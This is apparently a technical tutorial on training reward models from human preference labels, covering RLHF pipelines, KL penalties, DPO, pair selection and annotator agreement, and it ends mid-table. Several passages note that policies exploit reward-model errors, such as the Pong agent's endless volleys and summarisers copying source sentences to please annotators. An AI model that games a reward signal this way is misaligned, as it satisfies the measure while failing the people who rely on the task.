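# Training a reward model from labelled candidate outputs

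## What a reward model is and how it is trained offline

A reward model is a learned function that scores the output a system gives in a given situation. Developers use reward models mainly to train language models, the systems behind chat assistants, towards qualities such as helpfulness or good writing that nobody knows how to state as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, the environment supplies the reward, as a video game supplies points. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reward model as taking the environment's place, except that developers must first train it on people's preferences.

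The *state*, x, is all the information the model has when it produces an output. For a language model, this is the prompt and the conversation or task so far. A *candidate*, y, is one possible output for that state, such as an answer, a reasoning step or a call to a software tool. The *policy*, π, is the model that produces outputs, and π(y|x) is the probability that it produces y in state x. The reward model, r(x, y), returns one number for a candidate in its state. The *true reward* is the quality we actually want, which r only approximates.

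Take a user who writes, "I'm cooking pasta in a mountain hut at 3,000 metres. Should I boil it for longer than the packet says?" That message is the whole state. Suppose the policy gives four answers:

- A: "Yes. Water boils at about 90 °C up there, so give it a few extra minutes."
- B: "Probably a bit longer, yes."
- C: "Great question! Air pressure falls with altitude, so at 3,000 metres water boils at roughly 90 °C instead of 100 °C. Because your pot reaches the boil sooner, the pasta also finishes sooner. Take two minutes off the packet time, keep the lid on to save gas, and stir often so that nothing sticks."
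- D: "No. Water boils at 100 °C everywhere, so follow the packet."

An annotator, a person who labels candidates, ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst. Answer A is short and correct. B is correct but gives no reason. C is long and confident, and gets the physics right but the advice wrong. D is wrong throughout. A hurried annotator could easily have put C first.

### The pipeline

Developers first collect states, which for a language model are prompts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Some prompts came from users of OpenAI's programming interface and others from hired labellers. The policy then answers each prompt several times, choosing words with enough randomness that the answers differ.

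The next step is labelling, for which Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 *preference pairs*. Each pair consists of two candidates for the same state and a label marking the better one. The pasta ranking yields six pairs (A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D), and a ranking of nine answers yields 36.

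To fit the reward model, developers usually start from a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights so that the better candidate in each pair tends to score higher. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one candidate to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. For example, the fitted model might give A a score of 2, B 1, C 0 and D −2.

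They then freeze the reward model's weights. The frozen model can score answers that no annotator has read, which reduces the need for human labelling. Ouyang and colleagues then trained their policy on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

### Why people compare outputs

Writing the reward function by hand would avoid the labelling, and this works for a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that must clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often leads to behaviour that maximises the formula without doing what the designer intended.

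Text has the same problem. ROUGE, a formula for grading summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that ROUGE agreed with the paper's annotators about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models. On summaries from a policy trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level. The paper's reward models agreed with the annotators 62% of the time on those summaries.

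Annotators could also score each answer, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. When Christiano and colleagues tested both methods with simulated labels, comparisons worked much better for controlling simulated robots, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games. Comparisons are also easier for annotators, who only have to recognise the better answer and don't need to be able to write it.

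Asking a person to judge every action the policy takes is impractical, because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions because they used a reward model for the rest.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use is *best-of-n*, which means sampling n candidates, scoring them all, and giving the user the one with the highest score. In the pasta case, with n = 4, the user gets A. If the reward model had wrongly given C a score of 3, the user would get C. The policy never changes, and every question takes as much computing as generating n answers.

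Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy, so that high-scoring answers become more likely on the first try. Left to itself this process will find whatever outputs the reward model happens to overrate, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy ρ, typically the policy as it stood before this stage. *KL divergence* measures the distance:

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ], summing over all candidates y.

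It is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they part. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Training then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, ρ),

where β sets the price of each nat. Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that solves this exactly: π(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose that the four pasta answers are the only possible ones and that the reference policy favours C.

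| | Score | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% | 54.6% | over 99.9% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 30.1% | under 0.1% |
| C | 0 | 40% | 14.8% | under 0.1% |
| D | −2 | 10% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| Average score | | 0.50 | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.39 | 1.61 |

A small penalty per nat lets the policy collapse onto one answer, which is fine as long as that answer is scored correctly. If C is mistakenly given a score of 3, the optimal policy at β = 1 produces C 78% of the time, up from 40%, and at β = 0.1 it produces C almost always. The penalty limits how far an error in r can shift the policy, but it doesn't correct the error.

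Stiennon and colleagues say the KL term keeps the policy from collapsing to a single kind of answer and keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it in their style experiments to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they had asked annotators only about style. They adjusted β during those runs to hold the KL at 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing.

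The third use is filtering, in which developers generate many answers, score them, and keep only the best for further supervised training. In this example, they would keep A and perhaps B. Lambert mentions filtering and reranking for outcome reward models, which estimate whether an answer is correct, but the same procedure works with any score. A reward model can also rank whole policies. For example, Ouyang and colleagues chose the final version of their supervised model by its reward-model score on held-out prompts.

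Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. Rearranging Ziegler and colleagues' formula gives r(x, y) = β · log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] plus a term that depends only on the state, which cancels when we subtract the scores of two candidates for the same state. In the table's β = 1 column, the log-ratio is 1.00 for A and −1.00 for C, and the difference of 2 equals the gap between their scores. We can therefore adjust π directly until these log-ratios fit the annotators' pairs, and the resulting policy defines an implied reward. But DPO doesn't produce a standalone scorer for best-of-n, filtering, or judging new answers during training.

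### Offline and online collection

A reward model is trained offline when all its labels are collected before training starts. *Q-Probe* (2024) describes the offline learner as having a fixed dataset of states, candidates and labels, whereas an online learner can request a label for any candidate on a training prompt. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) treats it as usual practice to train the reward model offline, then freeze it and use it to score new answers from the policy.

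Early experiments trained the reward model online, while people were still labelling and the policy was still training. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people watch pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and choose the better clip. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which there was no obvious reward function.

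When the same researchers gathered all the labels at the start, results were poor. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score them, and played endless volleys. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered, where the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to continue alongside training.

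In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, and found that whether online collection helped depended on the task. For continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, 5,000 labels were enough, and policies from offline and online collection performed about equally well. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, annotators preferred the online policy on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (the Reddit figure is 71% in the paper's introduction). The researchers warned that training runs vary considerably and that the corresponding difference in ROUGE scores could be largely noise.

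Online collection also caused them problems. A bug in any one component stopped the whole system, and by the time a quality check caught a careless annotator, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model. Their summarisers copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news, apparently because annotators checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The team partly blamed the online set-up for their failure to notice this. They recommended working in batches instead, fitting the reward model to a labelled batch, freezing it, training the policy, and then sampling a new batch from that policy.

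Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model offline in 2020. They described this as moving "entirely to the offline setting", although they collected labels in several rounds and retrained their models between rounds on all the data collected so far. Annotators preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to the prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted. Annotators preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Most of the comparisons used to train its reward model were between outputs from supervised policies, and some were between outputs from policies already trained against a reward model.

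The Pong result did not stop any of this, probably because training changes a pretrained language model's behaviour much less than it changed the Pong agent's. The Pong agent began with random play, so its later play looked very different from its first clips. A pretrained policy under a KL penalty keeps producing answers much closer to the ones annotators labelled, and each new batch covers some of the change in its behaviour. Fresh data still helps. In *LIONs* (2024), a study of training recipes, DPO with 10,000 online samples did about as well on chat benchmarks as offline DPO with 100,000. The study used a reward model to label the online samples.

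### Where learned reward models are still in use

For mathematics and code, developers now often replace the learned score with an automatic check, either comparing the answer with a known solution or running the program. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, December 2025) describes a family of NVIDIA reasoning models whose training uses rules to check mathematics, execution to check code, and a learned reward model to score general helpfulness and creative writing. The reward model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 82,000 preference pairs. The developers kept mathematics prompts away from it because including them in early experiments lowered the score on AIME 2025, a competition-mathematics benchmark, by 2%.

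Even so, the reward-model stage improved the policy's results on mathematics and code, which Wang and colleagues attributed to shorter and less repetitive answers. They dropped the KL penalty from this stage. They drew its prompts from the reward model's training data because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. On open-ended benchmarks, its training runs that used a reward model on chat prompts scored well above those that used only automatic checks. From the fifth pass through the data onwards, mathematics and code scores were similar across runs, while the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, rose with the share of open-ended prompts that the reward model scored. A repeat of the run that mixed mathematics and chat prompts scored within 2.1 points of the original on every benchmark but one,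 so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. However, AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, and a policy trained to score well with one learned judge may more easily score well with another.

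## Choosing prompts, sampling candidates and deciding which to compare

Before labelling begins, developers choose the prompts, how many candidates to sample for each prompt, which models to sample from, and which candidates to compare. These choices limit what a reward model can learn. If annotators only see pairs of nearly identical answers, even careful labels will provide little information about quality.

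### Where prompts come from

Developers take prompts from users' conversations, pay people to write them, or reuse public collections. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the public collections ShareGPT, a set of conversations with GPT-4, and UltraFeedback, which gathers about 64,000 prompts from six sources. If a collection contains hardly any legal drafting, a reward model trained on it has little basis for scoring legal drafts.

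He and colleagues varied one choice at a time. A judge model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored each answer from 0 to 9. The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs, trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model on them with DPO, and tested it on up to six benchmarks. Because DPO trains the policy directly, these results are only indirect evidence about a separate reward model.

To filter prompts, the researchers have five different models answer each one, have the judge score the answers, and compute the variance of the five scores. For example, scores of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 have a variance of about 1.0, and scores of 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9 about 6.2. Prompts with a variance of 1.5 or less gave better results than prompts with more, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts. They also gave better results than prompts that judge models had rated as well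 written, by 2.2 points on average.

The researchers argue that high-variance prompts produce pairs in which one answer is obviously broken, so the model learns only to avoid obvious errors. But the filter sets no minimum variance, so a prompt whose five answers all score 7 passes even though it offers nothing to compare. The filter therefore has to be combined with a rule for choosing pairs.

A state can also be a whole conversation. Lambert's *Preference Data* explains that when annotators label every turn, the conversation usually continues from the answer they preferred. One conversation therefore supplies several states. For Lambert and colleagues, using multi-turn prompts raised the score on the second turn of MT-Bench, a conversation test, by 0.7 points but brought no gain on single-turn benchmarks.

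### How many candidates, and how varied

Sampling more candidates per prompt gives a wider range of quality, but with diminishing returns. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers to one prompt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best and worst of two answers differ by 1.13. With four answers the difference is 2.06, with eight it is 2.85, and with sixteen it is 3.53. Doubling the number of candidates also doubles the compute needed to generate them. The number of possible pairs grows faster, from 28 with eight candidates to 120 with sixteen.

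Developers don't have to label every pair of candidates. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) sampled eight candidates per prompt and labelled only one of the 28 possible pairs, so the extra candidates required more computation but no more labelling.

The sampling temperature, T, controls how much the candidates differ. Sampling at temperature T raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If the policy gives one word 80% and another 20% at T = 1, the split becomes 94% to 6% at T = 0.5 and 67% to 33% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the policy always picks the most likely word, so every candidate is the same. Yang and colleagues sampled at T = 1 from the 50 most likely words, and He and colleagues used a high temperature for the policy's own answers. Neither team compared temperatures,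 so we can't tell from their work which temperature is best.

A temperature that is too low shows up in the labels. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, write the chance that an annotator labels a pair correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·Δ)),

where Δ is the gap in true reward and β is the annotator's skill (a different β from the price of KL divergence). Take β = 1 and treat the pasta scores from the previous section as true rewards. Annotators then put A above D, a gap of 4, 98% of the time. They put A above B, a gap of 1, 73% of the time. For two rewordings of A that differ by 0.1, they are right 52% of the time, which is nearly a coin flip.

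Because β and Δ enter only as a product, more varied candidates improve the labels just as better annotators do. If gaps follow a bell curve with variance 1 and β = 1, annotators label about 67.5% of pairs correctly, and at a variance of 4 they label 77.8% correctly. (Sun and colleagues attach these percentages to the variance of a single candidate's reward, but their formula yields them only for the variance of the gap.)

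Developers can tell that the sampling temperature is too low when annotators often disagree or ask for a tie button, and when the fitted reward model predicts held-out labels little better than chance. When the temperature is too high, the candidates are easy to label and nearly all the labels are correct, but the reward model mostly learns to reject rambling that the policy would seldom produce in normal use.

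### On-policy data and repeated collection

Candidates can also come from other models, which adds variety. The argument against relying on these candidates is that a reward model is reliable only near the outputs it was trained on.

Suppose annotators had compared only short pasta answers, such as A, B and D. A reward model could fit those labels by rewarding any mention of water boiling at 90 °C. Answer C also mentions this but gives the wrong advice. With no answers like C in the data, nothing corrects the rule, and a policy trained on the model's scores may learn to give such answers. The Pong agent's endless volleys were a failure of this kind.

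"On-policy" has a looser meaning for preference data than in reinforcement learning, where it refers to samples from the latest policy. Lambert uses it for candidates from the current family of models. He says the need for such data is poorly documented, though he cites *RewardBench 2* (2025) as evidence that it matters.

Meta collected human labels in weekly batches for Llama 2, a family of models it released in 2023. Lambert counts 14 stages of collection. Ziegler and colleagues had recommended a similar batch-by-batch routine in 2019.

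Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as six weeks of deliveries. Developers spend the first weeks calibrating the instructions, and they throw out more of the data from those weeks than of later data. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A team whose training isn't ready by then has to keep paying for comparisons between outputs of a model it doesn't trust.

Yang and colleagues tested different ways to divide 30,000 prompts among three rounds, using a reward model in place of human annotators. When the rounds shrank from 15,000 to 10,000 to 5,000 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers to reference answers 13.5% of the time, compared with 13.1% for equal rounds and 12.1% for growing ones. When the reward model that had supplied the labels was the judge, equal rounds did slightly better than shrinking ones, 19.6% to 19.4%, and growing rounds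 again did worst. Growing rounds may have done worst because a better early policy supplies better candidates for later rounds, but the differences are small.

Studies disagree on whether on-policy data is better than a pool of answers from many models. *LIONs*, a 2024 study of training recipes, favoured fresh samples from the policy, while He and colleagues found in 2025 that a mixture of the two sources was best. For each prompt, they took four answers from the policy before training and four from a pool of other open models, then built pairs with the same distribution of score gaps in every condition. Pairs of one policy answer and one outside answer gave average scores 1.4 points higher than outside answers alone and 2.6 points higher than policy answers alone, so outside answers alone beat policy answers alone by about 1.2 points.

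This doesn't refute the case for on-policy data. The researchers drew all four policy answers from one supervised model, which they describe as homogeneous, and never refreshed the answers during training. The *LIONs* samples, by contrast, were online. I expect on-policy data to help most where the policy moves far from its starting point, which a single pass of DPO doesn't test.

One risk of mixing sources is that the reward model may learn to recognise which source an answer came from. Average answer length in the model pool ranged from 261 to 1,002 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the sources are easy to tell apart. He et al. kept the half-and-half mixture but made the policy's answer the preferred one in every pair, and the average over three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 23.4. When the outside answer was always preferred, the average fell to 15.9, below the model's score of 16.9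 before any preference training.

Part of that second collapse is specific to DPO, which was lowering the probability of the policy's own outputs in every pair. A separate reward model would not have this problem, but it could still learn the shortcut, so developers should check that each source model both wins and loses a fair share of its comparisons.

### Building pairs from a pool

After sampling candidates, developers need a rule for pairing them. The table shows four rules applied to the pasta answers, whose scores are 2, 1, 0 and −2, and the share of labels that would be correct under each rule at β = 1.

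| Rule | Pairs | Average gap | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A–D | 4.0 | 98% |
| Best against random | A with B, C or D | 2.3 | 86% |
| Adjacent ranks | A–B, B–C, C–D | 1.3 | 78% |
| All pairs | all six | 2.2 | 86% |

Comparing the best candidate with the worst gives clean labels, but here it trains the reward model only to prefer a sound answer to a false one. The training data never compares A and C, the confident answer with the wrong advice, and the reward model would need to tell those two apart in best-of-n. Yang and colleagues describe this rule as the usual one in repeated collection, but point out that it is expensive with human annotators, who have to read every candidate to find the best and worst.

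Pairing the top-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one covers more kinds of mistake. According to Lambert, UltraFeedback and datasets derived from it use this rule. Pairing answers with adjacent ranks concentrates the comparisons on fine distinctions and produces the noisiest labels.

Using every pair, as the InstructGPT paper does, gets the most data from a ranking, but the pairs are not independent. Suppose the correct order of four candidates is A, B, C, D, and a hurried annotator puts C first but leaves the others in order. Two of the six labels are then wrong (C over A and C over B), and both come from the same misjudgement. Six pairs from one prompt therefore provide less information than six pairs from six prompts.

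The answers' absolute quality matters as well as the gap between them. With similar gaps, He and colleagues got results 9.4 points better from pairs whose preferred answer scored 8 or 9 than from pairs whose preferred answer scored 6 or less. I wouldn't assume this holds for reward models. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, so a mediocre preferred answer is a poor training target, whereas a reward model needs to rank mediocre answers too. Lambert notes that models can learn from a well-labelled pair even when both answers are wrong.

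### Comparing answers to different prompts

All these rules compare answers to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require this, because a reward model gives each pair of prompt and answer a number, and any two numbers can be compared.

The paper argues that comparing answers to different prompts widens the gaps in quality. Two answers to the same prompt differ only through the policy's randomness, while answers to different prompts also differ because the policy handles some prompts better than others. If average quality varies as much across prompts as answer quality varies within a prompt, the variance of the gap doubles. When that variance starts at 1, doubling it raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to about 72.5%. The paper proves that comparing across prompts cannot lower this share for a broad class of symmetric, single-peaked distributions,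 provided that annotators' accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

To test this, the researchers sampled two answers per prompt from six versions of Gemma and Llama 3, using prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. A trusted "gold" reward model served as the annotator, with noise added. Using 40,000 pairs, they trained some reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt and others on pairs of answers to different prompts. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers. The models trained on answers to different prompts picked better ones, as scored by the gold model.

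They then controlled the diversity directly by generating ten answers to each prompt, having the gold model rank them, and keeping either the two middle-ranked answers or the best and the worst. With the middle-ranked answers, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a reward model that improved on the base model, and comparing answers across prompts helped substantially. With the best and worst answers, comparing across prompts made little difference and did no evident harm.

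Sun and colleagues also report that the average gap between randomly sampled pairs was similar to that between middle-ranked pairs, and conclude that ordinary sampling often lacks diversity. The similar gaps are hard to reconcile with their bell-curve assumption, under which two random answers would be over four times as far apart as the middle two of ten. Developers can check the gaps in their own data by scoring a sample of candidates with an existing reward model.

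My main doubt is whether annotators can compare answers to different prompts. A gold reward model scores every answer on one scale, but a person would have to decide whether a correct answer about pasta is better than a decent poem about autumn, and people may not agree on what that question means. The reward model might also learn which prompts are easy, which is useless in best-of-n because every candidate answers the same prompt. The best-of-500 results show that this didn't cancel the benefit in simulation. With human labels, I'd first try to get more varied answers to each prompt.

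### Choosing the pairs whose labels would teach most

Active selection uses the current reward model to decide which pairs to label next. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from the idea that developers need to know which candidate is better, but not always by how much.

Let z be the difference between the two candidates' feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Let θ̂ be the reward model's fitted weights. The predicted score gap is then θ̂·z. Around it lies a confidence interval that extends a distance D(z) on each side. If the interval excludes zero, the order is settled. If it includes zero, the label is worth buying, and the rule is to choose the pair with the largest value of

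D(z) − |θ̂·z|.

This is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. The width depends on the labels collected so far:

D(z) = c · √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ p(1 − p) · zzᵀ.

The sum runs over the labelled pairs, p is the modelled chance that the first candidate wins, and c sets the confidence level. Labelling a pair narrows the interval for other pairs with similar features. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.018 for a gap of 4. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a label on a near-tie therefore adds about 14 times as much information about the size of the gap as a label on a pair with a gap of 4.

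Consider three unlabelled pairs:

| | Predicted gap | Width D | D − gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Pair 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Pair 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Zhao and Jun's rule would select pair 3 for labelling. Choosing by the widest interval alone would select pair 1, whose order is already settled, and choosing by the smallest gap alone would select pair 2, where little uncertainty remains.

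They also work out a simple case with d unrelated pairs, where every pair has a true gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the widest-interval rule needs d/ε² labels and their rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200.

The main experiment used Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The researchers froze a small language model, Gemma 2, and trained only a linear scoring layer on its features, adding labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, training on the comparisons their rule selected gave more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than random selection or four other selection rules. D-optimal design, which selects comparisons to reduce overall uncertainty in the weights, did well early and then stalled. Choosing pairs with the smallest gap started slowly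 and nearly caught up.

They also had the trained reward models pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. On average, their rule did better than all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets. But some of the confidence intervals included zero, and the advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones.

I find the accuracy result encouraging, but it may not carry over to ordinary reward-model training, because the formula for D assumes fixed features and ordinary training changes them along with the weights. The formula also assumes that earlier answers did not influence which pairs came next. Active selection breaks this assumption by design, so the intervals are useful but not guaranteed to be accurate.

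### Small gaps or moderate gaps?

Yang and colleagues recommend labelling the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps, while He and colleagues recommend those with moderate gaps. If both are right, the studies must differ in some other way.

Yang and colleagues began with a Llama 3 policy that had already had one round of DPO. For each prompt, they computed the gap in DPO's implied reward for all 28 pairs of candidates and had a gold reward model label one pair. Choosing the pair with the smallest absolute gap gave better policies than choosing at random, and choosing the pair with the largest gave worse ones. Over three rounds, policies trained on small-gap pairs kept improving, while those trained on random pairs improved and then declined.

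He and colleagues sorted pairs by the difference between the judge's two scores. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave results 1.3 points better on average than pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.4 points better than pairs with a gap of 4 or more. The order was the same when a different judge supplied the scores. The two studies agree that large gaps are worst and disagree only about small ones, where the difference is modest. On ArenaHard, moderate gaps were 0.2 points better than gaps of 1.

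The training method is unlikely to be the reason, since both teams used DPO on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The stage of training could matter more. Yang and colleagues note that Muldrew and colleagues, who had earlier started from a base model with very few labels, favoured large predicted gaps because they change the weights more.

A better explanation is that the two gaps measure different things. The judge's gap estimates how much the answers differ in quality, while the policy's gap is its current prediction of that difference, which was often wrong. The policy's ordering matched the gold model's in 63% of the pairs chosen for their large predicted gaps and 55% of those chosen for their small ones. Many pairs with a small predicted gap must therefore have differed clearly in quality, and the policy had the most to learn from those pairs.

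Label noise probably accounts for the rest. A judge that gives one answer 7 and another 8 might reverse them if the prompt were worded differently, so a gap of 1 often yields a doubtful label. Yang and colleagues used the gold model both to supply the labels and to grade the policies, so even the closest pair had a correct label by that measure. Small gaps still won when GPT-4 did the grading, which suggests that noise is only part of the explanation. Neither team added noise while keeping the selection rule fixed, so the role of noise is my inference.

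Zhao and Jun give another reason not to choose pairs only because their predicted gaps are small. In a synthetic test with 100 pairs, they made 40 close pairs that all differed in the same direction. The smallest-gap rule used its labels on those pairs and left many easy pairs unsettled. It did worse than every other method, including random selection.

Developers can use both gaps, because they become available at different times. The predicted gap and its uncertainty are known before labelling, so developers can use them to choose which pairs to send to annotators. A judge's score gap is known only after the judge has scored the answers, and developers can then use it to drop near-ties before training.

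## Labels from people: formats, agreement and error

Once developers have chosen which candidates to label, they decide what to ask the annotators. An annotator reading the four pasta answers could pick the better of two, score each one, or write down what is wrong with C. The table shows what a careful annotator might enter under each common format.

| Format | Entry for the pasta answers | What is missing |
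|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | A over C | How much better A is, and why |
| Graded choice with a tie | A much better than C | Why, and any small preference that the annotator calls a tie |
| Graded choice without a tie | A much better than C | Why, and whether a "slightly better" was really a tie |
| Separate ratings, 1 to 5 | A 5, B 4, C 2, D 1 | The order of answers with equal ratings |
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | The size of the gaps |
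| Ratings per attribute | C: correctness 2, clarity 5, verbosity 4 | How much each attribute should count |
| Written reason | "C explains the boiling point correctly but tells the cook to shorten the time." | A number, and anything the annotator didn't notice |

### What the formats record

Most developers train on binary choices even when they collect more detailed labels. In its early work on its assistant Claude, Anthropic used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Lambert notes that the researchers still reduced each label to a binary choice before fitting the reward model.

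A rating scale with an even number of points has no middle option, so the annotator has to pick a side. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset whose annotators chose among six grades, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. A seventh option covered pairs in which neither answer was valid. The researchers left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences. Annotators still had to label true ties, and the instructions told them to prefer the shorter answer when everything else was equal, so some ties count as evidence that shorter answers are better.

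The same annotators also rated each answer separately, which allows a direct comparison of the two formats. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the graded preference. But annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings, and the ratings alone don't capture those preferences. In early experiments, Bradley-Terry models trained on preferences computed from ratings were also comparatively poor.

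Ratings show whether an answer is any good. Ratings of 2 and 1 make it clear that answers C and D both give bad advice, which the label "C over D" does not show. But people use scales differently. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, lists inconsistent use of the scale and a pull towards the middle among the usual problems. For *HelpSteer2*, the dataset that supplied those ratings, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate both answers to a prompt one after the other, so that a clearly better answer would get a clearly higher rating.

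HelpSteer2's annotators scored five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Correctness had a 0.94 correlation with helpfulness, so it added little information beyond the helpfulness score. Verbosity had only a 0.06 correlation with helpfulness, so a model that learns to predict both can separate an answer's length from its quality.

A full ranking becomes harder to produce as the list grows. Annotators can instead mark only the best and worst few, or sort the candidates into tiers.

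Written reasons take longer, and their value depends on the purpose. The 2026 survey trained simple classifiers to predict which answer most annotators had preferred in each pair of HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's later dataset. One annotator's binary choice supplied most of the information, and that person's strength score and written reason added only a little. This is partly because the majority preference is itself a tally of binary choices. The reasons did help to predict how strongly the annotator felt, but not once they were shuffled among annotators. They are also the only format in the table from which a developer can learn that an annotator misread the question.

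### Recruiting and instructing annotators

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. In a screening test, the researchers measured how often each applicant agreed with them when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, graded the applicant's own answers to sensitive prompts, and asked which topics and cultural groups the applicant felt able to judge. The pass marks were flexible, set at 75% agreement and an average grade of 6 out of 7. Those who passed received training and written instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

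Those instructions asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but the order of priority changed during the project. Annotators put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model was therefore trained on labels that followed different priorities from those used to judge the resulting policy. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that OpenAI published the full instructions and later deleted them, and he has put a recovered copy online. He says such documents normally stay inside the laboratory.

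The HelpSteer datasets are the best documented open examples since then. For the original *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. One person rated each response. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators, with at least three rating each response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions to label 40,476 pairs. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics prompts, work experience in software engineering for code prompts, and fluency in the relevant language for prompts in the 13 languages other than English.

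HelpSteer3's instructions rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity normally count only as tie-breakers. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first answer, even though it has more errors, because the user asked about the winner. By the same rule, C's correct physics can't make up for its wrong advice about the pasta.

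Instructions also determine which prompts never get a label. HelpSteer3's annotators had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and anything unsafe. The team also dropped any pair that even one annotator marked as having no valid answer. This rule would probably exclude the pair C and D, although a reward model may later have to choose between two bad answers.

### Measuring agreement

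*Raw agreement* is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It makes annotators look better than they are, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the raw agreement. The chance agreement, p_e, is what we would expect if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. The table gives two invented cases with 100 items each.

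| Question | Both choose the first option | Both choose the second | They differ | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the left or the right answer better? | 40 | 33 | 27 | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
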